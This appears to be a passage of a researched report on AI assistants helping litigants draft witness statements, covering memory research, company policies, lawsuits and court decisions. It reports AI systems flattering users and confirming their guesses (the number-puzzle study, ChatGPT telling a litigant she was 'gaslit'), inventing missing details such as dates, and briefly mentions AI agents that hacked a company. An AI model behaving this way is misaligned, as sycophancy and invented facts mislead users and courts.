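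*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) demonstrated this with a number puzzle. In the study, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, while the AI model GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel they were right, although that sequence fits both rules. Seeing 2-8-14 would show them their mistake.

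Only 5.9% of people using ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, but the group's average confidence in their answers rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Results were similar for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses. When people saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. That last figure is less certain because more people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating.

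The explanation uses Bayes' rule, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h), under which belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* should depend on how well *h* predicted the data and how likely *h* seemed beforehand. This works if the data come from the world independently of the hypothesis. If the assistant picks an example because it fits the hypothesis, the hypothesis will always seem to have predicted it well. Even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the assistant chose its examples will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

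Suppose the tenant asks whether it makes sense that they rang on 3 March. The assistant might reply that the ceiling was already dripping that day and that most people report a leak promptly. Both points fit a call on 3 March, but neither rules out that the tenant waited until the 20th. The tenant now has two reasons to feel sure but still has no evidence of a call.

Participants in the puzzle experiment were not recalling an event. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Those who used a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

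The researchers measured how people judged the conflict, not how accurately they remembered it. But affidavits in family cases often mix judgment with memory. A parent who has become surer that the other parent was to blame may write "he screamed at me" where they would once have written "he raised his voice", without feeling that the memory has changed.

### Practising the answer

Lawyers and psychologists often worry that rehearsal makes witnesses more confident without making them more accurate. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) studied how repetition affects accuracy by interviewing people twice about a filmed event. In the second interview, people recalled more, including new details, but also made more errors. The proportion they got right stayed about the same.

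These interviewers were trying to draw out memories, whereas an assistant in a mock cross-examination may supply the answer. Practice can also preserve mistakes, since people tend to repeat errors from their first account in later ones. We can still only guess whether practising with an AI assistant raises confidence. The closest evidence is the number puzzle, in which confidence rose over three rounds of agreement, but the puzzle didn't involve practising testimony.

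Rehearsed testimony might also sound more like a memory than it is. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* discusses a study in which researchers tried to convince adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. The researchers judged that 35% of the accounts reflected a full or partial memory, but only 14% of participants said they remembered the event. More participants (52%) believed it had happened, whether or not they remembered it.

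This distinction matters for a statement of truth, in which the witness declares a belief. A tenant who has worked out that the call must have been on 3 March can honestly sign a statement giving that date, but it would still be wrong to write "I remember ringing on 3 March". A judge could easily mistake that belief for a memory if the tenant has practised a vivid answer about having just paid the rent.

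### Questions that help people remember

Waiting also makes testimony less complete. In an experiment reported in *Look into my eyes*, witnesses gave an average of 67.5 correct details after one day and 37.1 after six weeks, while the number of wrong details hardly changed. A computer avatar collected about as many correct details as a human interviewer.

Psychologists have developed ways to help witnesses remember more without suggesting answers to them. The best known is the cognitive interview, which many police forces use. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, recall how they felt at the time, and report everything, however trivial. The witness may also recount the events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint.

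*Drawing to Remember* tested the first of these techniques on older adults. Those who sketched the scene to help them picture it gave an average of 29 to 34 correct details, allowing for statistical uncertainty, compared with 20 to 24 for those who neither sketched nor pictured it. Picturing the scene without drawing it helped less. A tenant could try this alone by sketching the room with the leak and marking where they stood with the phone.

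The self-administered interview puts similar instructions into a booklet that witnesses complete without an interviewer. Horry, Hughes and colleagues, in *A meta‐analytic review of the Self‐Administered Interview©*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that witnesses who used the booklet reported more correct details than those who reported in other ways, but their accounts were slightly less accurate.

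Its later benefits are less certain. Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, report that the smallest effect on later recall in earlier research was about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. In their experiment with 93 students, those who had typed or spoken an early account also recalled more a week later, but they were just as likely as the others to pick up false details from a misleading news report. By contrast, Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, found no gain in correct details after one to two weeks.

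A chatbot can collect an early account too. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, studied 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer, and the rest gave no account. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, the human interviewer's group 52.5, and the group with no early account 38.2. The chatbot group was also slightly more accurate than the group with no early account (88.9% against 85.2%).

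ChatCharlie asked straightforward questions and stored the answers. It did not tell witnesses they were right or turn their answers into a better story. A general assistant could do the same if the litigant asked, but few people are likely to open one ten minutes after a ceiling starts to leak. Most will turn to it when a court form arrives, perhaps months later, when they have forgotten much of the detail and know which answer would help them.

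The order of work may therefore matter more than the choice of assistant. A tenant who writes down "early March, I think" before asking what the law requires can compare that note with later drafts. The note won't stop the tenant's memory from changing, but it can show the tenant, and perhaps the judge, that it has changed. The complainant in *R v FGD* had a stronger record of this kind, a police interview from before the AI use.

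### Disputes that last for years

No published experiment seems to have followed real litigants as they used AI to recall a family or tenancy dispute. The existing experiments used short videos, written summaries and puzzles, and their participants did not risk losing a home or time with their children.

The effect on litigants could be larger or smaller than in these experiments. People probably remember events in their own home better than events in a stranger's shop, and may have messages and bank records to check their memories against. But a parent describing two years of handovers has to separate dozens of similar evenings, and may find it hard to reject a suggestion about which one ended in shouting. Litigants also want a particular answer to be true, and may discuss the same evening with an assistant many times over several months, whereas most of the experiments involved a single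 conversation.

A comparison with preparing without AI is also missing. A tenant without an assistant still talks to a sister, reads the landlord's statement and goes over the argument at night, and any of these can change a memory. Earlier research reviewed by Gomes and colleagues found that misleading details have a stronger effect when they come from another person than from a source such as a news report. An assistant that asks neutral questions might distort the tenant's memory less than a friend who takes the tenant's side.

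Researchers could test some of this by recording a staged dispute between a landlord and a tenant over several weeks, then having people prepare statements with an assistant, with a friend or alone. Real cases usually have no recording, so nobody can say for certain whose memory has changed.

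## What do AI assistants do when asked to shape testimony?

AI companies publish rules for their assistants, and researchers have tested some of the results. The rules forbid fraud but hardly cover the more ordinary request to make a true but weak statement sound better. The outcome of such a request depends largely on whether the assistant asks questions before it writes.

### What the companies' rules cover

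OpenAI's usage policies set out what customers may do with its models. Its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework, describes how the models should behave.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for deceit or fraud. They don't mention testimony, but a tenant who asks ChatGPT to invent a phone call for a witness statement would break that rule. The policies also forbid automating high-stakes submissions in areas such as law and housing without human review. A tenant who reads the draft before filing it would presumably meet that requirement, even if they missed a wrong date.

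ChatGPT's terms on legal advice have changed. The earlier terms, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, barred using the service for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The current terms bar people from building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others. Read literally, that restriction doesn't cover a tenant who asks about their own case. The difference may be small in practice, since The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that the October 2025 update had not changed how ChatGPT handled legal questions. Bloomberg Government reports that Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to shift liability to users.

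OpenAI's Model Spec is more directly relevant. Under the 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should follow a user's instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a limited, safer answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include rules against lying, sycophancy and helping with illicit behaviour.

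It is unclear how a rule against lying applies to a draft in the user's voice, because "On 3 March I telephoned my landlord" is the tenant's claim, not the assistant's. A better fit is another rule on the same list, that the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. An assistant following it would have told the tenant with the leaking ceiling that it was assuming the message of 3 March went to the landlord. But OpenAI classed this rule as a guideline, its weakest category.

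Models don't always follow their makers' rules either. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and did worse on the rule about regulated advice. Newer models have replaced both, and the averages cover many subjects besides law, so they are a poor guide to how often an assistant today would add a date of its own to a witness statement.

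### Untidy questions

People without lawyers seldom ask well-organized legal questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the usual tests of legal AI therefore overstate how much it can help these people. In those tests, somebody has already organized the facts and removed the irrelevant ones, which is a large part of a lawyer's job.

Researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law school exam questions, and made them harder to read. Some versions had a typo every two, three or four words. Others had 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on either side of the question, or two such sentences between each of its parts. Three small OpenAI models generally got fewer of the altered questions right, though more typos did not always lead to more mistakes. The models' ranking also changed, so the model that works best for a lawyer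 may not work best for a tenant.

The experiment is modest evidence about today's assistants because it tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, and the best current models probably handle misspellings much better. Few people mistype every second word, either. But Lou and Shin chose scenery because it is easy to ignore, and a tenant's story about taking in parcels for the landlord's mother is harder to separate from the claim.

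For testimony, what a model does when the user leaves something out matters more. Lou and Shin cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline to answer questions when they lack the necessary information. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average. A model that does better in a law exam might therefore be more likely to make up a missing date. In Lauritsen and Westermann's experiment, GPT-4o similarly added that a tenant's ruined computer was used for work.

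### Adam, Eve and the same facts

In family cases, advice may also vary with the parent's gender. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictional Czech divorce and asked four models how the parents should share the children's time. In each run, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children three hours away without consent. Half the runs named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other half Parent1 and Parent2. They ran every combination 20 times on each model and got 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880.

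The table shows the average share of the children's time that each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% |

Eve took parental leave and earns less than Adam, so it is fairer to compare her with Parent2, who differs from her only in name. Naming this parent Eve added about 14 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and three or four with GPT-5 nano and Gemini, but subtracted slightly less than one with Llama. Naming the other parent Adam subtracted less than two points with every model.

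The Claude figure may be unreliable. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, the model gave her an average of 66.6% of their time, against 2.9% for Parent2 on the same facts. When she had been violent to Adam, she got 67.9%, while Adam got 27.3% for being violent to her. Those last two shares add up to about 95%, so each is close to what the other parent would have received. If the model sometimes listed Adam's share first and the researchers' program recorded it as Eve's, a low share for Eve would look like a high one. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did no significance tests.

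They also asked for a predicted outcome, not an affidavit, but a prediction can affect what a parent swears to. A father who expects to lose may emphasize the mother's drinking more, and a mother who expects the judge to forgive a sudden move may not bother to explain it.

### "Make my statement stronger"

Suppose three tenants type this same four-word request. One wants the insults taken out and the messages put in order. Another rang on 20 March but wants to sound certain that it was 3 March. The third isn't sure when the call was and would be happy with whatever sounds best.

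A lawyer would hear the same words, but could ask for the phone bill, read what the landlord has filed and notice how the tenant reacts to an awkward question. The assistant can't phone the sister and has no case file. It has only the tenant's account and whatever the tenant uploads, which may be only what helps the tenant's case.

The best response is to put the events in order, cut the insults, quote the messages and keep "early March, I think". That helps an honest tenant and is nearly useless to a liar, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which one is asking. If 1,000 tenants sent the request and 50 of them planned to lie, refusing would turn away 950 honest people, and the 50 could ask for a "clearer" statement instead. Doing whatever the user asks would give the 50 the false certainty they want, and probably add it to some honest tenants' statements too. These numbers are invented,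 but the best response is the same for most plausible numbers.

A flat rule against making statements more certain would be wrong too. If the tenant finds a phone bill that shows a call on 3 March, the statement should give the date with more certainty and say that it comes from the bill.

Assistants tend to tell users what they want to hear, which makes this harder. A program officer at Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, told Law360 that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". But an assistant will often answer yes to a leading question, or praise an account before testing it, as in *R v FGD*.

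### Six checks an assistant could make

An assistant could start by asking for the tenant's account in their own words, before it explains the law or drafts anything, and keep that text unchanged. A careful lawyer does something similar in a first interview. The assistant's questions should be open-ended. OregonLawHelp has a prompt that asks for "open-ended, non-leading questions" to put to a friend who is a witness in a housing case, and litigants could request the same kind of questions for themselves. The saved account makes later changes visible, but it does not stop someone who lies from the start.

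Next, the assistant could ask how the tenant knows each fact. "Do you remember the call, or did you get the date from the message to your sister?" would probably have caught the mistake about 3 March. An assistant can ask this about forty facts at no extra charge, while few clients would want to pay a lawyer to do the same. A client who is lying can simply claim to remember, but a lawyer is better able to check the answer against documents the client didn't choose.

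Where the tenant has not supplied a fact, the draft could leave a blank. Lawyers' drafts often have blanks too, but a lawyer can ask the client for the missing date. A tenant with a hearing the next day may see the blank as something to fill in, and guess. A note saying that "early March" is an acceptable answer would help prevent guessing, but it would not stop anyone from entering a false date.

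Marking added details would copy what the lawyers did in *Resolution Trust*, when they told Barbara Erhart which statements in her affidavit had not come from her. This is fairly easy for names and dates, but harder for words like "clearly" and "thoroughly", which change how sure the tenant sounds without adding a separate fact. Marking can also miss a bad inference. A program that looked only for new dates would not mark 3 March, because that date was in the tenant's messages. The marks are also removed from the clean copy, so the judge never sees them.

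An AI assistant's refusal to invent facts is the nearest equivalent to a lawyer's refusal to offer false evidence, but it achieves less. A lawyer who refuses keeps the false statement out of everything the lawyer files, whereas the tenant can easily type in what an assistant refuses to write. Refusal does more good when the assistant offers an honest alternative to the false statement, as Emanuel Whiteside's lawyer did.

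Finally, the assistant could explain the oath or statement of truth just before the tenant signs, plainly and in the tenant's first language, and ask them to confirm each paragraph. A lawyer's warning probably carries more force, because the lawyer may have to tell the court if the testimony is false. Tenants could easily click through the assistant's version without thinking about it. The explanation might stop someone who was drifting into a lie, but not a determined liar, who already knows what the signature means.

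A tenant who lies consistently from the first message can get past all six checks, because each depends on the tenant's answers. The checks mainly help honest people with poor memories, but even they can lose patience with twenty questions and switch to an assistant that writes the statement at once.

### Who answers for the result?

No bar association can discipline an AI assistant. OpenAI can close the account of someone who breaks its rules, but that person can switch to another company's product the same day. The litigant who signs the statement therefore carries nearly all the responsibility. A lawsuit in Illinois and a bill in New York would shift some of that responsibility to AI companies, although both concern legal advice more than testimony.

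#### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces the dispute to a disability claim that Graciela Dela Torre settled with the insurer in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to try to reopen the case. The insurer alleges that more than 60 filings followed across two lawsuits.

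In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. The licensing claim relies on an Illinois statute that bars any "person" from practising law without a licence. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not do their legal work for them. Illinois courts count preparing "papers incident to actions" as practising law, and those papers would seem to include affidavits. A broad ruling against OpenAI could therefore affect how AI assistants help people draft testimony as well as legal arguments.

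In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its motion, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026), describes ChatGPT as "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew of the chats through its monitoring. It has also cited a report in which OpenAI described a group of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

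A lawyer's duty to keep out false testimony depends on what the lawyer knows. When an AI assistant helps prepare testimony, the two sides disagree about whether the software's knowledge or the company's would count.

Software companies have faced such claims before. Law360 cites *Janson v. LegalZoom*, in which a federal court in Missouri let customers pursue a claim that an automated document service was practising law. But non-lawyers at LegalZoom reviewed the documents, and nobody at OpenAI does that for an ordinary user.

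OpenAI's terms may also matter. Nippon Life says the terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice until October 2025, after many of Dela Torre's filings, but The Decoder reports that earlier versions contained a similar warning. A lawyer who spoke to Law360 expected the October wording to protect OpenAI from claims involving people who used ChatGPT after the change, but the company has since replaced that wording.

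The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and the judge had both sides' arguments on dismissal. Kalish notes that Nippon Life did not rely on a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services, though that law looks like the more obvious choice.

#### New York's bill

New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in April 2025, was originally much broader than it is now. The first version would have made a company liable if its chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed legal practice if a person gave it. Users could have sued for damages, and the company could not have avoided liability by telling them they were talking to a machine.

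The law teacher Oliver Roberts argued in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the ban would reduce access to justice. Companies would switch off anything close to legal help to stay safe, Roberts wrote, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. Roberts proposed a narrow law against chatbots that falsely claim to have a licence or a human professional's review.

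In May 2026 the bill's sponsors amended it substantially in that direction. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would now forbid an operator to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a lawyer or another licensed professional. The amended bill drops private lawsuits and would instead let the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day. A disclaimer would still be no defence, but an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

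The amendment answers most of Roberts's objection, since an assistant could still explain a court form or draft a statement if it didn't pose as a lawyer. It also puts almost no limits on how an assistant shapes testimony. An assistant could change a tenant's "early March" to "I clearly remember telephoning my landlord on the morning of 3 March" without posing as a lawyer, because it would be writing as the tenant.

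## How have judges reacted to statements that look AI-written?

Judges have mostly accepted that people without lawyers will use AI to write their statements, but several have given those statements less weight because they could not tell whose words they were reading. The AI use clearly changed who won in only a few published decisions. Employment tribunals have given the fullest reasoning. Decisions from family, housing and small-claims courts deal much more with invented legal citations than with AI-written accounts of events.

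### Family, housing and small-claims cases

A judge who doubts a statement can ask how the witness wrote it. In *M v F* (2026), an English family case, a witness had used an AI tool to help create a statement. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations (AI or otherwise)*, the witness faced detailed questions about this at a hearing to decide which alleged events had taken place, but the judge still could not work out exactly what the tool had done and was cautious about how much weight to give the evidence. In *AI in the family courts*, family lawyer julia507 supports this caution because a court can't properly test a statement if nobody can explain how it was produced.

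A parent's account of their prompts seems to be only a partial guide to whether their testimony is reliable. A parent who can't reconstruct a month of prompts may still be able to say which room an argument took place in and who left first, and the court can test those answers. A parent who gives a muddled account of the prompts may also be honest. In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had mixed their own work with a chatbot's were bad at remembering a week later which parts were their own.

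A magistrate in Singapore, Soh Kian Peng, went further in June 2026 and did not rely on a husband's AI-assisted statements. The husband wanted a protection order against his wife, who he said had deprived him of food. He had also cited a case that did not exist (Chua, 2026, *Judge calls man out for AI use over fictitious case cited*). He told the magistrate that he had used AI only for first drafts and blank affidavit templates, which he then revised. The magistrate noted how fast he had produced the statements, their peculiar syntax, and his switching between "I" and the third person to refer to himself.

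The husband lost, but probably not because of the AI. He had testified that he used to buy three five-kilogram bags of flour and carry them more than 1.2 kilometres home, which the magistrate thought unlikely for someone so weak. Two videos also showed him holding his ground against his wife. The magistrate stressed that litigants may use AI but must take responsibility for what it produces, especially when they offer it as evidence.

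The most detailed criticism of such statements in a dispute between relatives comes from outside the family courts. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), two brothers without lawyers asked the High Court in Leeds to decide what should happen to their father's body. A district judge had ordered them to follow Practice Direction 57AC, the strict rules on witness statements in business cases, and had warned that the court might exclude a statement that broke them or give it less weight. One brother, Jason, and his former wife disclosed that they had used a "digital assistant" (ChatGPT) for limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation.

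Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* explains why Judge Klein could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words. Both witnesses said that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words, which is hard to reconcile with it correcting their grammar, and the judge did not have their first drafts to compare. The judge suspected that the phrase "digital assistant" either came from ChatGPT or was meant to obscure its use. The judge also saw "no good reason" for two sophisticated people with a spellchecker to use ChatGPT. Someone with dyslexia or limited English would presumably have had a better reason.

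The judge treated both witnesses' evidence cautiously, but this does not seem to have decided the case. Jason wanted his father buried in France, and his brother William wanted him cremated. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) explains that the judge ordered a Christian funeral and burial in England. This respected part of the father's wishes and avoided the delay and uncertainty of a French burial in a place where the family had no connections.

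The law firm calls the reduction in weight "somewhat draconian", since nobody had really suggested that ChatGPT added false facts, and a lawyer could have given much the same help. That comparison is a little generous, because Practice Direction 57AC requires a lawyer to base the statement on a record of what the witness said. For someone working alone, the closest equivalent is a saved first draft, and Jason and his former wife would have been much better placed if they had produced theirs.

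In housing cases, tribunals have complained mainly about submissions, but this can also affect how they view testimony. In *Holloway v Beckles* (August 2025), an English landlord applied for a ruling that leaseholders had broken their lease (summarised in Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal Property Chamber and Upper Tribunal*, 2026). The leaseholders had no lawyer and cited three cases that did not exist. The First-tier Tribunal (2025) accepted that they had not meant to mislead it, but held that the mistake affected their credibility because it showed "a lack of care in the preparation of evidence". It also ordered them to pay costs, which News on the Block's *Can I use ChatGPT (or any other AI) to represent me* gives as £750.

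Carelessness with citations is weak evidence about whether people are telling the truth about their own home, because leaseholders know what happened in their flat even though few can tell a real tribunal decision from an invented one. The Court of Appeal was more forgiving in *D (a child)*, a family case in which a mother without a lawyer had relied on AI-generated legal argument. According to julia507, Lord Justice Baker called this "entirely understandable" but insisted that every party must check that the cases they cite are real. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* quotes the judge as absolving her of "any intention to mislead the court".

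Small-claims decisions about AI use mostly concern parties who offer a chatbot's opinion as evidence. In *Maxwell v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025), a passenger claimed compensation for a cancelled flight, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal gave no weight to what ChatGPT had told him. Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases* describes an applicant in the same tribunal who asked a chatbot which signs show that a horse needs dental work, then had it summarise a vet's findings from the clinic's records, and submitted the output as proof.

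Tom Macintosh Zheng, who wrote the column, keeps a database of Canadian decisions that flag AI misuse. By June 2026 it contained 28 in which the problem was something other than an invented case. Of those 28, 25 involved self-represented litigants and 20 came from tribunals. Some litigants had relied on legal rules with no source, others had used false quotations from real cases, and the newest group had used AI to make evidence. Almost all of the 28 litigants received a warning at most, and the highest costs award was $910. But losing the evidence can hurt a litigant more than paying costs. Quebec's labour tribunal rejected all the AI-generated research that a worker had submitted to prove that his job caused his shoulder injury.

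These decisions are a poor guide to how a judge would treat the tenant's statement about the leaking ceiling. An adjudicator can ignore a chatbot's opinion of a horse because the chatbot has never seen the horse and is not a witness. The tenant, however, claims to know what happened, whoever chose the words, and the judge can ask questions about it. Zheng also collected only decisions that flagged misuse, which leaves out statements that judges accepted without comment.

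Statements that look AI-written may be very common. Andrew Bloch, a circuit court judge in Indiana, told The Indiana Lawyer that he sees litigants using AI in family cases every day (*AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*). He recognises it from simple formatting choices typical of ChatGPT and Claude. AI use has not yet decided the outcome of a case in his court, and it seldom calls for a strong response. Bloch can only count the use he notices, and a parent can remove the formatting by pasting the text into a plain document.

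### What employment tribunals have done

Employment tribunals in Britain and Northern Ireland have had to think harder about AI-written testimony, because a written statement usually replaces the witness's oral account. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* explains that the witness adopts the statement as their evidence and the other side then cross-examines them on it. This procedure is more like that of an Australian family case than that of an English small claim, where the judge may never order a statement.

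The sharpest objection came in *Hegarty v NI Fire & Rescue Service*, a disability discrimination claim brought by a man who represented himself. Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning* reports that Employment Judge Sheils called his use of AI "a very disturbing development", because witnesses adopt their statements as their own sworn testimony. Tughans adds that the use of AI "immediately cast a shadow" over the statement's validity and weight. A judge had told the claimant to put only factual evidence in his statement, but he included very little and mixed it with opinion and legal argument, so he had to add new evidence during cross-examination.

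The claimant said he had used AI only to analyse the legal points, but it harmed his case there too. The earlier judge had mentioned a 2022 case to warn him of a difficulty with his claim, and the AI wrongly concluded that the case helped him. He lost because he had brought the claim too late and could not show that extending the time limit would be fair. The tribunal also found his evidence unreliable throughout, so his use of AI probably did not change the outcome.

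Within weeks of that decision, another Northern Ireland tribunal was less concerned about AI use. In *Humphrey v Martin*, the respondent, who traded as a skin clinic and had no lawyer, admitted in cross-examination that AI had helped with "setting out" her evidence. The claimant's barrister argued that the statement deserved less weight because it was not in the respondent's own words. The tribunal disagreed. The AI use did not harm its view of her evidence, because she had adopted the statement and nobody had raised a specific concern about its contents or where parts of it came from.

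One tribunal found the fire service claimant's use of AI disturbing because a witness adopts a statement as their own, and the other found the clinic owner's use acceptable for the same reason. The difference probably has more to do with the quality of the statements than with any principle. The claimant's statement lacked the evidence the tribunal needed, while the barrister could not point to anything wrong with the clinic owner's except who had worded it.

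In *Warrener-Iglesias v Coretech Security Services*, an English judge treated parts of the claimant's statement differently. The most obviously ChatGPT-written parts were platitudes and bare assertions, which were unpersuasive anyway, and the judge gave them "still less weight" because they were not the claimant's words. The parts about the claimant's life and activities seemed to be his own material in more formal language, and the judge did not hold the AI use against him for those. ChatGPT might have prompted him to include some of that material, since it "knows what boxes need to be ticked", but the judge thought such prompting was very similar to what a solicitor does with a new client.

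This approach would work well on some of what an assistant might write for the tenant. A sentence like "I have always valued open communication with my landlord" would get almost no weight, while a list of the days the ceiling dripped would keep its weight. But the approach would probably miss the worst error, the date "3 March", which came from the assistant's misreading of a message to a sister. Judges would find that error much harder to spot than padding, because the date is short and specific and looks like something only the tenant could know.

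In *Wright v SFE Chetwode*, the judge noticed a contrast between what a claimant had written and what she could say aloud. Miss Wright alleged that her employer had unfairly dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. She had used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions, then added her own details. According to rradar, Employment Judge Adkinson found these documents wordy but relevant, and her oral arguments "vague". The judge had "a strong feeling" that she was pursuing a claim she did not understand, but made allowance for the difficulty of speaking against experienced lawyers and declined to discuss the use of AI in general. According to the Law Gazette, Miss Wright had to pay a deposit and £1,000 towards the other side's costs before the case could continue.

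The contrast clearly affected how the judge saw her claim, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the order. A claimant who wrote a weak claim without help might also have had to pay a deposit. The judge doubted that she understood her legal case, not that she was telling the truth about the cheese. People who struggle to explain whistleblowing law can still describe clearly what they saw at work.

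A contrast in the facts would be more worrying. If the tenant's statement describes a phone call in detail but the tenant can't say anything about it at the hearing, the judge has good reason to doubt that the call happened. Sarina Gibbon, the New Zealand tenancy adviser, similarly warned in The Lawyer Mag that tenants who let AI invent events will face questions about them, and "you're not going to be able to answer them".

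In *Kaloudi Tsikni v Kontis & Alphakon Limited*, the tribunal had doubts about a statement that the claimant, whose first language was Greek, had drafted with ChatGPT. It recalled her to give evidence in Greek through a translator, and found that she had suffered sexual harassment. The other side asked the tribunal to reconsider, partly because they thought using ChatGPT for witness evidence was not allowed. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* (2025) reports that the tribunal refused. It had known about her use of ChatGPT when it weighed her evidence, and was satisfied that she had been questioned enough.

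Further questioning seems the fairest response to a witness with limited English, because the tribunal could hear her account in words that ChatGPT had not chosen. It can show whether a witness can tell the story without the statement, but not whether an earlier conversation with an assistant changed what they remember. If the tenant's memory had changed, she could still say "3 March" in any language and sincerely believe it. Questioning also takes time and an interpreter, and a ten-minute eviction hearing has little time and may have no interpreter.

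didlaw concluded from the case that employment tribunals have little interest in how a witness gets the facts onto the page. The fire service decision shows that this isn't true of every tribunal.

### Requests for plain words

Some judges have asked only for simpler writing. In *Whelan v Gensight Ltd*, another employment case that Tughans describes, the judge thought the claimant might have been "much better served" by setting out what he wanted to say in his own words instead of using AI. This advice on how to present a case was much milder than the criticism in the fire service decision.

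*CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, often mentioned alongside these cases, concerned submissions rather than testimony. CX had won £53,782.86 for discrimination and harassment, and asked the employment tribunal to reconsider the award in an application of four documents totalling 47 pages. The Law Gazette reports that Employment Judge Annand thought AI had composed the documents, and found them long, highly repetitive and in places difficult to understand. The judge asked parties to make their points in a single document in their own words. The application failed because it had no reasonable prospect of changing the decision, which left the original award in place. A shorter application would presumably have failed for the same reason.

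Two of England's most senior judges are more positive about AI than these tribunals. The same report quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, the master of the rolls and head of civil justice, as saying that AI-generated submissions from litigants in person are "often, if not always, more concise" and make more sense. CMS reports that Baroness Carr, the lady chief justice, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that AI can help such litigants get access to justice.

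Both were talking about submissions, where AI wording matters less because an argument that a debt is too old to collect is equally good in the litigant's words or a chatbot's. In testimony, the wording is part of the evidence. A judge can learn from "I think I rang in early March" roughly when the tenant called and how sure they are, but a smoother sentence may leave out the uncertainty. CMS, a law firm, advises avoiding AI for witness statements altogether until there is more guidance, but that is harder for litigants who can't afford a lawyer to write theirs.

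### How judges recognise AI writing

Few of these judges had to detect AI use themselves. Jason Godwin disclosed the "digital assistant" in his own statement, and the clinic owner and the fire service claimant admitted using AI. Only the judge in CX's case seems to have relied on the writing alone. The decisions therefore show how judges treat litigants who admit using AI, but little about how well judges can detect undisclosed use. They also give litigants an unfortunate reason not to disclose it, since Godwin's evidence might have been given full weight if he had said nothing.

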